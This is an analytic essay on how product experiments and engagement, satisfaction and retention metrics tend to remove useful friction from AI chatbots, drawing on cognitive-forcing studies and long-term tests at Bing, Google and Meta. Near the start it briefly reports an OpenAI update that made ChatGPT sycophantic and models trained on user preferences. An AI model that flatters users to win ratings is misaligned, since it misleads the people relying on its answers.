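# How satisfaction and engagement metrics select against useful friction in AI products

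## How product tests decide what survives, and why friction is at a disadvantage

Companies that make AI products, such as chatbots, coding assistants and tutoring programs, keep adjusting the model, its instructions and the interface after release. They choose which changes to keep largely by experiment. Some users get the new version while others keep the old one, and the company compares how the two groups behave and how they rate the version they used.

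Friction is any step, delay or required effort between a user and what the user asked for, such as a login page or a chatbot that asks for the user's own answer before showing its own. Designers are right to remove most friction, but some of it helps people catch a wrong answer or remember what they have learned. The worry is that the usual experiments measure the drawbacks of an extra step but not its benefits, so designers remove the helpful friction too.

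### From candidate to launch

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after an update went wrong, gives the fullest public account of the process for ChatGPT. Engineers start from a pre-trained model, which has already learned the patterns of language from a large body of text. They train it on examples of good answers, and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness and safety, as well as whether users like the answer. Teams try many small adjustments separately and merge the promising ones into a candidate version.

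The candidate then goes through offline evaluations, which are sets of test questions that need no users. Experienced staff spend time talking to it (OpenAI calls this a "vibe check"), and the company runs safety tests. After that, a small number of real users get the candidate in an A/B test, an experiment that gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares the results. Because users are assigned at random, a clear difference between two large groups almost certainly comes from the version and not from the people. However, the test can only detect differences in results that the company records.

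Those results go onto a dashboard. A satisfaction metric measures whether users say they like something; OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and side-by-side comparisons where a user picks one of two answers. An engagement metric measures how much people use the product, in clicks, time spent or messages sent. Retention is the share of users who come back after a day, a week or a month. In BG2Pod's *ChatGPT* (2026), a podcast interview, the interviewer asked Nick Turley, who runs the ChatGPT product, to spread 100 points over these measures. Turley put all of them on long-term retention, reasoning that if people return after three months, ChatGPT is solving their problems.

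Users' preferences can shape a model during training and later help decide, in product tests, whether it ships. According to the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, ChatGPT showed users head-to-head comparisons millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices.

Teams use a launch rule to decide from test results whether to ship a version or drop it. Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, describe the common rules from inside Netflix, which runs thousands of A/B tests a year. Under the simplest rule, the team ships whichever version most improves one long-run business measure, such as retention or revenue. Real rules are more complex. Some require a statistically significant result. Some replace a slow measure like retention with a quicker one like engagement,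 which then serves as a surrogate metric. Others add guardrails, which block a launch if, for example, app crashes or calls to customer service increase.

### Useful friction, useless friction and the cancel button

Effective friction is friction that experiments have shown to improve the decision or the learning that follows it. A chatbot that makes people type a draft first does not qualify until someone has checked that their decisions or memory improved. Other definitions go by intention, so a design could meet them without helping anyone. İnan, Sicilia and colleagues (2025), in *Better Slow than Sorry*, define "positive friction" as deliberate moves that slow an interaction down for a long-term benefit, and they add that users may find such moves intrusive or unwelcome.

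Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, count friction as productive when it turns a user's attention toward the task, the user's own reasoning or the AI's answer. While preparing their experiment, they tried printing the chatbot's replies in randomly alternating capitals and making the text shake. Both changes slowed people down, but Chen and Gero dropped them because they made the replies too hard to read and use.

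Some obstacles serve only the company. The US Federal Trade Commission charged Amazon with deliberately making it hard to cancel Prime, its paid membership. Cancelling involved four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, according to the agency's description quoted in Fortune (2025). Amazon settled in September 2025 for a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds.

An obstacle to cancelling does well in a product test that measures retention, because a customer who gives up on cancelling counts as a customer who stayed. PBS reported that, according to the FTC's complaint, Amazon's leadership slowed or rejected changes that would have made cancelling easier. A team that uses only retention to decide what to launch will tend to keep a confusing cancellation process and drop a pause that would have saved someone from a mistake.

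### The selection argument

The case that testing works against effective friction has four premises:

1. Friction costs every user something at once, and the product records that cost.
2. The benefit goes only to those users whom the AI would have misled. It comes later, and the product usually keeps no record of it.
3. The launch rule uses only what the product has recorded.
4. Companies run test after test, so the same bias operates each time and its effects add up.

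If all four conditions hold, a product will lose its effective friction or never gain any, even if every test is honest and everyone on the team wants to help.

The evidence for the cost is strong. Chen and Gero had 24 people write short paragraphs with an ordinary ChatGPT interface and with six versions that slowed them down. All six raised workload, frustration and time spent. People needed about three minutes with ordinary ChatGPT; the slowest design, which refused prompts of fewer than twenty words and kept its replies to half the prompt's length, more than doubled that. On average every one of the six took longer than writing the paragraph with no AI at all. Companies have noticed the other side of this. Turley credits roughly a third of ChatGPT's growth to removing friction, and names the end of compulsory login as one of the biggest moments. (Nobody supposes that the login page was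 helping people think.)

The argument that metrics select against friction is strongest for ratings and retention, but message counts can favor it. One of Chen and Gero's designs limited the chatbot to a single sentence per reply, and participants sent about six messages with it, versus two with ordinary ChatGPT. A team that counted messages would have judged the design a success.

A step that makes people check an AI's advice helps only when the advice is wrong. Experiments on cognitive forcing, meaning designs that make people think before they accept advice, have found that it helps in this way but is less popular with users. In *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, published in Communications of the ACM, the psychologist Giuseppe Riva predicts that professionals in medicine or law may put up with such designs, but that users of consumer products typically abandon them,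 however much their decisions improve. This prediction is his expert judgement, not a measured result.

Whether product tests record the benefit of friction varies by product. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), written from Spotify, lists engagement, revenue and resolution rate as typical outcomes for products that use language models. Resolution rate differs from the other two because it can capture this benefit. A company whose chatbot handles customer complaints can see whether a customer came back within seven days with the same problem, so a clarifying question that prevents a wrong fix would improve the measured rate. A general chatbot has no such signal, because a user can ask about a lease or a rash, read the reply and close the window without reporting how things turned out.

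The bias against friction can begin before launch. İnan and colleagues cite earlier work on the preference data that companies use in training, which found that human raters usually rejected answers that expressed uncertainty. Saying "I'm not sure" adds a little friction because it leaves some of the work to the reader. They also note that common ways of scoring dialogue systems penalise each additional turn, so asking a clarifying question automatically counts against the system.

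The fourth premise has some mathematics behind it. Chou and colleagues consider a team that ships every change with a positive measured effect on a quick metric, and ask what this does on average to the thing the team really wants. Under the simplifying assumption that true effects follow a bell curve around zero, the average gain per test is proportional to

C / √(V + 2W/M)

where C is the covariance between a change's true effect on the quick metric and its true effect on the real goal, V is the variance of the true effects on the quick metric, W is the random noise per user and M is the number of users in each group. Everything under the root is positive, so the sign of C settles the direction. For most changes C is probably positive, because a faster or more accurate product pleases people and serves them too. Now take only the changes that add or remove effective friction, and let the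 real goal be good decisions. If the premises are right, C is negative for this group, and each round of testing makes decisions a little worse on average. A larger test doesn't help. Raising M shrinks the noise, and the team then picks the wrong version more reliably.

A small bias in a launch rule matters when a company applies the rule often. Chou and colleagues reanalyzed 123 past Netflix tests and estimated that a different launch rule would have made the total gain on the company's main measure 33% higher.

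### An invented example

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a team tests a version of a chatbot that asks users for their own answer before it shows the AI's. Of 10,000 users who get this version, 200 leave when they reach the new step. Of the 9,800 who stay, 980 get a wrong answer from the AI, and 294 of those catch the mistake because they have their own answer to compare it with. Suppose also that nobody leaves the old version during the test, and that all 294 would have accepted the wrong answer without the new step.

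| What happens | Users | What the dashboard shows |
|---|---|---|
| Leave at the new step | 200 | Retention down two percentage points |
| Stay and get a right answer | 8,820 | Slower sessions, perhaps lower ratings |
| Stay, get a wrong answer, accept it | 686 | Ordinary use |
| Stay, get a wrong answer, catch it | 294 | Ordinary use, or a thumbs-down |

The new step fails the launch rule because losing two points of retention is a heavy loss. The 294 people in the last row leave the old version content with a wrong answer, and some of them press thumbs-up. In the new version they know the answer is wrong and some press thumbs-down, so the step's one benefit can, perversely, show up on the dashboard as a fall in satisfaction.

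Whether the team was wrong to drop the step depends on how serious the mistakes are and how often the AI makes them, which the dashboard doesn't show. If the step takes twenty seconds, the 9,800 people who stay spend about 54 hours on it in total, or eleven minutes for each mistake caught. That is too long to spend avoiding a dull film, but well worth it to avoid the wrong dose of a medicine. If the AI gave a wrong answer one time in a hundred instead of one in ten, and users caught the same share, each catch would take nearly two hours.

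The 200 who leave may not be typical either. *Drag or Traction* (2026), a study of designers who used AI to generate ideas, describes a tension in which the people who most needed friction were the least likely to accept it. One participant pasted in the AI's output unchanged when nothing slowed them down, and rejected the slowed-down versions outright. If that pattern is general, the new step drives away the people it would have helped most, and counting the mistakes caught among those who stay will make the step look better than it is.

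### Objections

Users may have good reason to dislike friction. One of Chen and Gero's participants reasonably complained about having to "supply 100 words to get back 50 words". People also seem to slow down by themselves when the stakes are high. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used an AI system to classify 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Users accepted the output as it was in 21% of conversations about trivial tasks but only 13% of high-stakes ones, and the high-stakes conversations were nearly twice as long. These figures don't establish that users caught the mistakes.

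Much friction does not work, and users are better off when a product test leads to its removal. The design in Chen and Gero's study that most resembles the invented example asked people for a tentative answer first, and it was the only one of the six that did not improve their recall of what they had written. Some participants dodged the constraints, including one who met the minimum prompt length by typing repeated letters. The study can't settle whether friction works, because it had only 24 people writing single paragraphs, and recalling a paragraph is a different skill from spotting an error. Still, its results put the burden of proof on anyone who favours friction.

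Retention may in time reward real help, because people return to products that serve them well. OpenAI takes this view. Its *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, and announced reminders to take a break during long sessions. Anthropic's users also came to favor a slower product that worked better. In March 2026 the company reduced how much its programming tool Claude Code "thought" by default before replying, because long waits annoyed some users. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, most users stayed on the quicker setting, but enough of them complained about the quality of the work, and preferred to wait, that the company reversed the change a month later. Programmers, though, can run the code and see that it fails. For retention to reward friction in general, users have to find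 out that an answer was wrong before the test ends.

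## Experiments where people did better with the design they liked less

In a laboratory, researchers know which of the AI's answers are wrong, so they can measure how many mistakes people catch and compare that with how much people like the design that helped them. Product tests usually don't measure how many mistakes people catch. Arguments for friction rely on a small number of such experiments. The best known is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests, and a less famous one about a board game fits the argument better.

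Students in a 2019 study by Louis Deslauriers and colleagues preferred easy, passive lessons and thought they learned more from them, but objective measures showed that they learned more from demanding lessons. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) cite this study in *To Trust or to Think*. They suspected that a design that forced people to think when using AI advice would likewise help them, but that people would like it less.

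### The meal experiment

They wanted to reduce overreliance, which means accepting an AI's suggestion when it is wrong. They recruited 260 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They excluded 49 who kept choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate and 12 who had seen only designs the paper leaves out, leaving 199.

Each question showed a photograph of a meal. The participant first picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavor from another list of about ten. Someone guessing would get the ingredient right about 10% of the time and both choices right about 1% of the time.

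Buçinca and colleagues simulated the AI, which let them control its mistakes. It identified the right ingredient to replace 75% of the time. In the other cases, it failed to recognize the ingredient highest in carbohydrate and recommended replacing the second highest, which never had much carbohydrate. Each suggestion came with an explanation that gave the estimated carbohydrate savings and flavor similarity for four possible replacements.

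Participants worked with no AI, with a simple explanation design, or with a cognitive forcing design. In the simple designs the suggestion and explanation appeared at once, and one version added a confidence percentage when the AI was unsure. There were three forcing designs:

- On demand: the suggestion stayed hidden until the participant clicked a button to see it.
- Update: the participant answered alone, then saw the suggestion and could change the answer.
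- Wait: a message announced that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

Each person used two designs and answered twelve scored questions with each, three of which came with wrong advice. The averages for each kind of design were:

| | No AI | Simple explanations | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
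| Found the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Both choices right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Both choices right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Would like to use it often (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Found the task difficult (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| Found the system complex (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs raised the share of people who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. People with no AI managed 49% on the same questions, so the forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. They worked mainly by reducing how often people followed the wrong suggestion, from 64% of the time to 48%.

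Across all questions, though, the scores were 56% and 57%, which is no real difference. Buçinca and colleagues had predicted that forcing would improve overall performance, but they report that the data didn't support this. Someone who always followed the AI would have found the right ingredient on 75% of the questions, a higher score than any group's.

The three forcing designs did about equally well, which is a little surprising because the wait design is hardly more than a pause. On a statistics blog in 2022, Jessica Hullman suggested using the effect of simply making people stop and think as a baseline that any cleverer design should beat. No design in the meal experiment clearly beat that baseline, although the groups were small enough to hide a modest difference.

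### Whether people disliked the forcing designs

The average ratings in this experiment don't establish that people liked the cognitive forcing designs less, although the usual summary is that forcing works and people dislike it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), for example, describes the forcing designs as "less liked by participants". The gap in preference, 3.78 against 3.62, was small enough for chance to explain, as was the gap in trust. People found the forcing designs significantly more complex, but no more difficult to work with. They also clearly preferred either kind of AI help to none.

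The claim of a trade-off rests largely on correlations. People who liked and trusted the system more did worse on the questions where the AI was wrong, and people who found the task harder did better on them. But a trusting person will tend to rate any AI highly and follow its mistakes, whichever design they use. The correlation between liking the system and doing worse could therefore appear even if the designs had no effect on how much people liked them.

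Buçinca and colleagues are partly responsible for the overstatement. They wrote in their abstract that people gave the least favorable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, but the forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another in either ratings or results.

Participants who scored high on need for cognition, a personality trait that captures how much someone enjoys mental effort, did like forcing less. Buçinca and colleagues measured the trait with a short questionnaire and split participants at the median. Among high scorers, forcing lowered preference from 3.75 to 3.44 and trust from 3.89 to 3.56, and both drops were significant. Among low scorers, trust was 3.93 with either kind of design, and preference rose from 3.73 to 3.86, which could be chance.

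The people who liked forcing less gained more from it. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of high scorers who got both choices right from 2% to 11%. Among low scorers, it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. Both groups improved a lot when only the choice of ingredient was counted. In *Drag or Traction*, the people who most needed friction were the least willing to put up with it, whereas here the low scorers, who don't enjoy thinking hard, had no particular objection to the extra step but got less out of it.

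An experiment with 199 people is too small to show whether a difference of 0.16 points on a five-point scale is real, so the insignificant gaps shouldn't reassure a product team much. A company that tests each version on a hundred thousand users can find out, and if the difference is real, it will count against the forcing design under the company's launch rule. Measuring how often users found the right ingredient wouldn't have helped the design either, because the result was 57% against 56%.

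### How often the AI has to be wrong

The overall score stayed flat because a gain and a loss nearly cancelled. Since the AI was right on three quarters of the questions, the averages imply how people did on those. Let R be the percentage of people who found the ingredient when the AI was right.

Simple explanations: 0.75 × R + 0.25 × 8 = 56, so R = 72

Forcing designs: 0.75 × R + 0.25 × 27 = 57, so R = 67

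Forcing therefore lost about 5 points when the AI was right and gained 19 when it was wrong. The loss makes sense if forcing makes people less likely to follow the AI in general. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* describes a similar result from Fogliato and colleagues (2022), who found that people in a two-step procedure were less likely to agree with the AI's recommendation.

If the AI is wrong on a fraction e of questions, the average change in accuracy from forcing, in points, is

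19e − 5(1 − e) = 24e − 5

The change in average accuracy is zero when the AI's error rate, e, is 5/24, or about 21%. Forcing improves average accuracy above that rate and reduces it below. At an error rate of 5%, the formula gives a loss of 3.8 points.

The 21% threshold is only an illustration. Rounding in the averages could by itself move it anywhere from about 16% to 25%, and sampling error adds more uncertainty than that. The threshold also depends on what counts as success. If success means getting both choices right, the design lowers the success rate by about 4.7 points when the AI is right and raises it by 6 when the AI is wrong, which puts the threshold near 44%. The more important point is that a design can sharply reduce overreliance and still make people less accurate overall.

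High stakes do not by themselves lower the threshold. If every mistake is ten times as harmful, the gain and the loss both grow tenfold, and the threshold stays at 21%. But higher stakes do make it worth spending more time to avoid a mistake, as in the invented chatbot example. At the error rate in the experiment, forcing prevents about one mistake per hundred questions, so a 30-second wait on each question would take about 50 minutes for each mistake avoided.

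The threshold falls if the mistakes an AI leads people into are worse than the mistakes people make by doubting good advice. A doctor who overrules a sound suggestion will often pick another reasonable drug, but a doctor who accepts a bad one may prescribe something the patient is allergic to. If accepting bad advice is ten times as bad as rejecting good advice, the break-even equation becomes 190e = 5(1 − e), and the threshold drops to about 2.6%. The threshold can also rise, for instance where the AI gives mostly correct warnings of danger and friction encourages people to ignore them.

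But as models improve and make fewer errors, putting the same friction on every question will start to do more harm than good, unless the remaining mistakes are especially serious. The 5 and the 19 will also change. People may learn to second-guess a better AI less, which would shrink the loss, and its rarer mistakes may be harder to spot, which would shrink the gain. Buçinca and colleagues propose using forcing only in the small fraction of cases where it is likely to improve the decision, which would avoid most of the loss.

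### Confirming every move

Unlike the meal experiment, where people judged an AI's suggestions, *When Friction Helps* (Chen, Lougaris and colleagues, 2026) studied people judging their own decisions. They were using a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that users can't reverse. A program called a wallet usually opens a pop-up asking the user to approve each transaction, and developers tend to treat this as a nuisance. For example, Pump.fun, a site for trading joke cryptocurrencies, encourages a form of login that allows "zero confirmation trading".

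The task was Connect Four, in which players take turns dropping discs into columns and try to line up four. Each move was a blockchain transaction. In one version, players had to approve every move in the wallet's pop-up, and in the other, the moves went through automatically. Everything else was the same, including the computer opponent, which adjusted its strength to the player. All the players had used a blockchain wallet before, and their pay depended on time played and games won.

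The study had 109 eligible players in two waves. In the first wave, each game used a randomly chosen version, so some players got much more of one than the other. In the second wave, which had 39 players, Chen and colleagues balanced the order of the versions across each player's first four games. Those 39 won 21.2% of their games with confirmation and 9.5% without it. A search algorithm rated the quality of their moves from 0 to 1 against all the legal alternatives, and the score was 0.698 with confirmation and 0.647 without.

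The 109 players believed the opposite. On a seven-point scale, they agreed more strongly that they performed better without confirmation (5.48 against 3.61). They also thought the confirmation version made them more likely to make mistakes (4.77 against 3.63) and found it more frustrating (4.54 against 2.57). A team that chose between the two versions by user ratings would remove the pop-up.

This result gives reason to doubt that people will notice when a smoother product serves them worse. A game of Connect Four has a clear outcome, yet players still misjudged which version they did better with. One reason may be that they lost most games with both versions. A few wins and losses gave them little evidence for comparing the versions, while they could feel how smoothly they were playing on every move.

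Some of the benefit shows in the moves players took back. In the confirmation version, players could reject the pop-up and choose another column, and 35 of the 109 did so, 66 times in total. Average move quality rose from 0.616 to 0.737 in these cases, and the new move was better in 30, equal in 21 and worse in 15. Most players never cancelled a move, so if confirmation accounts for the higher win rate, it probably also made people more careful before they clicked.

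The evidence is still fairly thin. If the 39 players split their four games evenly between the versions, the difference in win rate comes to about nine games. A gap that size would occur by chance roughly one time in 23 if confirmation had no effect. In the first wave, players who had tried both versions also had a lower win rate without confirmation, by 7.9 points, but only the gap in move quality was statistically significant. Only 45 of the 70 eligible players in that wave had tried both versions, so some of the survey answers probably came from people who had hardly used one of them, if at all.

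Chen and colleagues did not record how long players thought about each move, so it is unclear whether the pop-up helped by adding time, by drawing attention back to the board, or by making the move feel final. A pause of the same length without a pop-up would have been a useful comparison. The researchers also acknowledge that the mistakes differ from those in real transactions. A Connect Four player fails to foresee a trap, while someone sending cryptocurrency overlooks a fee or falls for a scam. A familiar pop-up might do little to prevent scams.

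Four of the six researchers work at Mysten Labs, the company behind Sui, the blockchain that hosted the game. The result doesn't obviously benefit the company, though, and one of the four co-authored the kind of login scheme that makes approvals less visible to users.

### Questions about an AI's plan

AI tools increasingly show users a plan to check before carrying out a task. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether forcing people to think about the plan helps them notice its flaws. They had 214 people review AI work on five writing tasks, such as summarizing a news article or tidying up city council minutes. The researchers used GPT-4o to prepare a plan and a draft for each task. Three of the five plans had a deliberate flaw (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps), which carried over into the draft.

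Participants first rated how ready the work was. One group then answered a question about assumptions by picking a step of the plan and identifying what the AI must have taken for granted. Another group answered a what-if question by choosing the most critical step and considering what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback, which the researchers used to check whether each person had noticed the flaw.

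Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question reduced overreliance most effectively. It produced the lowest rate of overreliance, significantly lower than the what-if question, which produced the highest. But neither question differed significantly from clicking "Proceed", so these figures don't show whether either one reduced overreliance compared with no friction.

Ghosh and colleagues also fitted a statistical model of accuracy, meaning whether someone correctly judged that the work did or didn't have a flaw, to allow for differences between people and tasks. The assumptions group was the most accurate in the raw data but the least accurate in the model, at 33%, against 52% for the control group and 58% for the what-if group. The researchers call the two sets of results consistent, but as printed they contradict each other.

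The model also reverses the difference between tasks, with people less accurate on the flawed drafts in the raw data but more accurate on them in the model. The most likely explanation for the reversals is that someone coded the outcome backwards, so the model predicts wrong judgments. In that case, the assumptions question did beat the control, cutting the odds of a wrong judgment by about 55%. If the coding is right, the question made people less accurate. Until the researchers settle this, the experiment is weak evidence on whether the friction works.

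According to the abstract, users found the what-if question more helpful than the assumptions question, although it was less effective, but the difference in helpfulness ratings was not significant. People rated answering both questions significantly more helpful than answering either alone, yet there is no good evidence that answering both caught more flaws than answering neither. A team that went by perceived helpfulness would have shipped the version with both questions, which had the most friction. People can overrate effort as well as ease, perhaps because a process that looks thorough feels effective.

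In separate interviews, twelve people tried the assumptions question, the what-if question and the plain version, and their preferences were closer to the measured results. Six liked the assumptions question best and four the what-if question. One, who said the what-if question "interrupted my thought process", preferred no questions. The group was small, but its preferences suggest that the more effective friction is sometimes also the more popular.

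### Making the answer easier to check

Another way to force thought is to hold back part of the AI's explanation, so that people have to work out the rest. Sander de Jong of Aalborg University and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025). According to the summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), people were less likely to rely on wrong answers when they saw a partial solution than when they saw no explanation. They were least likely to do so when they saw the complete solution, which demanded less of them than the partial one.

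*Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) gives a plausible reason. It treats overreliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking the AI against what they stand to gain. Across five studies with 731 participants, overreliance depended on how hard the task was, how hard the explanation was to follow, and how much money was at stake. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI less effort than doing the task alone. People can check a complete solution line by line until they find a line that doesn't work, but with a partial solution they have to rebuild the missing lines before they can check anything.

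This also helps explain why the simple explanations did so badly in the meal experiment. The AI's mistake was to overlook an ingredient. Participants couldn't spot that from the carbohydrate savings for the replacements, and would have had to compare the AI's ingredient list with the photograph.

Friction can make an answer harder to accept or harder to check, and the argument for friction supports only the first kind. Where a clearer explanation would reduce overreliance, a team can use one without slowing anyone down, and the change is less likely to fail a product test. But such explanations aren't always available. For example, nobody can follow a medical prognosis line by line as they can a sum.

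Forcing has also failed on harder decisions. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias caused by the AI's recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition, who also benefited less from forcing in the meal experiment. Making people stop and think helps if they can then reach a better answer. Most people can spot the potatoes on a plate, but a patient's risk of violence is not as easy to see.

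All of these results also come from short encounters. The meal experiment took about 15 minutes and the study of AI plans about an hour. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) points out that researchers have mostly tested such designs within single sessions. People who see the same pop-up every working day may learn to click through it without reading, so the benefit would fade while the delay remained. They may also stop minding it, so dislike in the first week of a product test could disappear by the third month.

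## Search, advertising and notifications: when short tests gave the wrong answer

Search engine and social network companies can give a group of users a different version of a product for months and record how often those people return. In several such tests, deciding on the early results would have led to the wrong choice.

### A bug that raised revenue

A bug in an A/B test on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, once gave some users very poor results. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) report in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* that distinct queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. Microsoft's executives had set Bing's share of all web searches and its revenue per search as long-term goals, so a team that took those goals literally would have shipped the bug.

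People who can't find what they want search again in different words. They also click on more ads, because the ads look useful next to bad results. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and earns more until its customers go elsewhere.

The bug was a kind of friction. It made people work harder to reach the page they wanted and did them no good, but Bing recorded the extra effort as a gain. In another Bing test, extra code slightly delayed people whenever they clicked a result, and clicks appeared to rise. The delay had only given some browsers more time to report clicks that would otherwise have gone missing. Counting activity can therefore favor friction, but there is no reason to expect it to favor useful friction.

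Kohavi and colleagues dealt with the problem by splitting the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a stretch of searching that ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. In a test, the team decides how many users get each version, so the number of users isn't evidence of which version is better. Queries per session should fall when search improves, because someone who finds the right page straight away has no reason to search again. Sessions per user should rise, because satisfied people bring more of their questions to the search engine.

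Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone visits Bing ten times a month and types two queries each time, for a total of 20. Bad results raise that to 2.2 queries per visit, and the total rises 10% to 22. If the person then loses patience and visits only nine times, the total falls to 19.8. A team that tracks only total queries would see a 1% drop from the original 20 and miss the 10% drop in visits.

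Bing made sessions per user a key part of its launch rule. The team didn't just try to minimize queries per session, because a low figure can also mean that people gave up. Kohavi and colleagues say they would rather have counted the tasks people bring to Bing, but had no good way to identify them. The rule also weighs revenue against measures of users' experience, according to Kohavi, Tang and Xu in *Introduction and Motivation*.

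Amazon took longer to notice a similar problem with pop-up ads. Greg Linden (2012) recalled in a blog post about the Bing paper that the pop-ups had won A/B tests and stayed up for months, until staff could show that the ads were hurting both customers and revenue.

### Making search worse on purpose

Microsoft also deliberately made search results worse in a test. Song, Shi and Fu (2013), in *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, divided 2.2 million users into two groups and gave one an older, weaker ranking system for 47 days. Almost every query had at least one different result in the top ten, although the top few results often stayed the same.

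Queries per session rose by over 2% on the first day and stayed about 1% higher for two weeks. Sessions per user rose for three days and then began to fall, but the fall took almost two weeks to become statistically significant. The early rise in sessions could have been chance. Even so, a team that stopped after a week would have found a clear gain in queries per session and no clear loss of sessions.

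The damage is easier to see among the people who got the worst results. Song and colleagues picked out about 450 queries where human judges rated the old system's top three results much lower than normal Bing's. They compared 5,134 people who first typed one of those queries into the old system after the third week with 5,287 people who typed them into normal Bing. Sessions per user in the first group dropped by about 5% within days and by as much as 20% later. For about a week, the first group also typed more queries than the comparison group as they tried to get a decent answer, and then they typed fewer.

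They also changed what they used the search engine for. Before the bad results, about 40% of their queries were navigational, such as typing "facebook" to get to Facebook. Afterwards the share rose to 64%. They kept using the search engine, but they trusted it with easier tasks and probably took some of the harder ones elsewhere.

Across the whole test, the time between a user's first and last active day was about the same in both groups, and Song and colleagues found no sign that more people abandoned the search engine. But users in the treatment group were active on slightly fewer days, 4.500 against 4.515 for the control group. A team that tracked only retention, meaning whether each person came back at some point in the month, would probably have missed the problem.

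### Learning to ignore ads

Google had a similar difficulty with advertising. Showing more ads immediately produces more clicks, but people who see many poor ads may learn to ignore them. Google's researchers call this ads blindness, and the opposite change, where people become more willing to click, ads sightedness. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how they measured these changes.

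An ordinary A/B test mixes two effects, because the groups see different ads today and have also learned different things from the ads they saw before. The learning effect is usually much smaller, and the season or an unrelated product change can easily hide it. Hohnhold and colleagues found it basically impossible to correct for such changes statistically, so they changed the experiment to separate the two effects.

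In one design, the team runs the A/B test for months and then shows both groups the same ads. Any difference that remains in how often the groups click must come from what users learned during the test. The drawback is that the team can't measure this learning until the end.

To follow the learning as it happens, the researchers add another group that also sees the new version, drawn afresh each day from users who normally see the old one. On any given day both groups see the same ads, but only the long-term group has been seeing them for weeks, so the difference between the two measures what that group has learned so far.

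The same lingering effects had been a problem for Bing's researchers, because Bing reused its groups from one test to the next and old effects contaminated new results. Kohavi and colleagues describe a 47-day test after which the two groups kept visiting at different rates for about three weeks. Three months after a bug gave people a really bad experience, the affected group still hadn't fully recovered.

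In their 2015 conference paper *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and colleagues compared ten changes to the number and ranking of Google's ads. In each case, people's willingness to click drifted toward a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. The paper attributes the drift to the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked, meaning how relevant the ads were and how good the pages they linked to were.

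As a result, in 2011 Google gave users' satisfaction after clicking more weight in the auction that decides which ads appear. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for users and for the business. This is the company's own assessment, but Google depends on ad revenue, so it is unlikely to have made the cut for appearances.

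The team also built a formula that predicts long-term effects from short-term measurements, so that Google doesn't need a three-month study for every change. The formula covers ad quality but not interface changes, which the researchers found much harder to model. Having a chatbot ask for the user's own answer first is an interface change, so a team would probably have to run a long test to measure its long-term effect.

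### Fewer notifications

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a paper that grew out of a workshop of experts from online platforms and universities, describes a long test in which Facebook sent one group only the relevant notifications. Time spent fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the group with ordinary notifications. The paper doesn't give the size of either change, so the test is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

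The likely explanation resembles ads blindness. People who get many pointless alerts learn to swipe them away, and alerts become worth opening again once the pointless ones stop. The group with fewer notifications scored higher on time spent, an ordinary engagement metric. A long enough test could therefore show the benefit of sending fewer notifications without measuring whether people were better informed or made better decisions.

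Instagram, which Meta also owns, cut notifications without the early loss. Its engineers used to choose notifications by predicting which ones people would click. They switched to estimating how much difference each notification would make, since someone who was about to open the app anyway doesn't need an alert. Meta (2022) reports that Instagram then sent far fewer notifications with no decline in engagement. *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) describes cutting the number again by penalizing repetitive notifications, and reports a higher click rate. That is weak evidence of a benefit, because dropping the least interesting notifications raises the average even if nobody clicks more.

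Long tests don't always favor restraint, though. The image-sharing site Pinterest spent over a year testing badges, the little counters on an app's icon. Sigerson and colleagues report that the badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first. The gain later shrank to 2.5%, but even that would not have persuaded Pinterest to remove them.

### How long is long enough

These cases have a common structure. A change has an immediate effect, a, and a learned effect that builds up gradually to a final size, b. If the learned effect reaches half its final size after h days, the total effect on day t is roughly

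a + b × (1 − 2^(−t/h))

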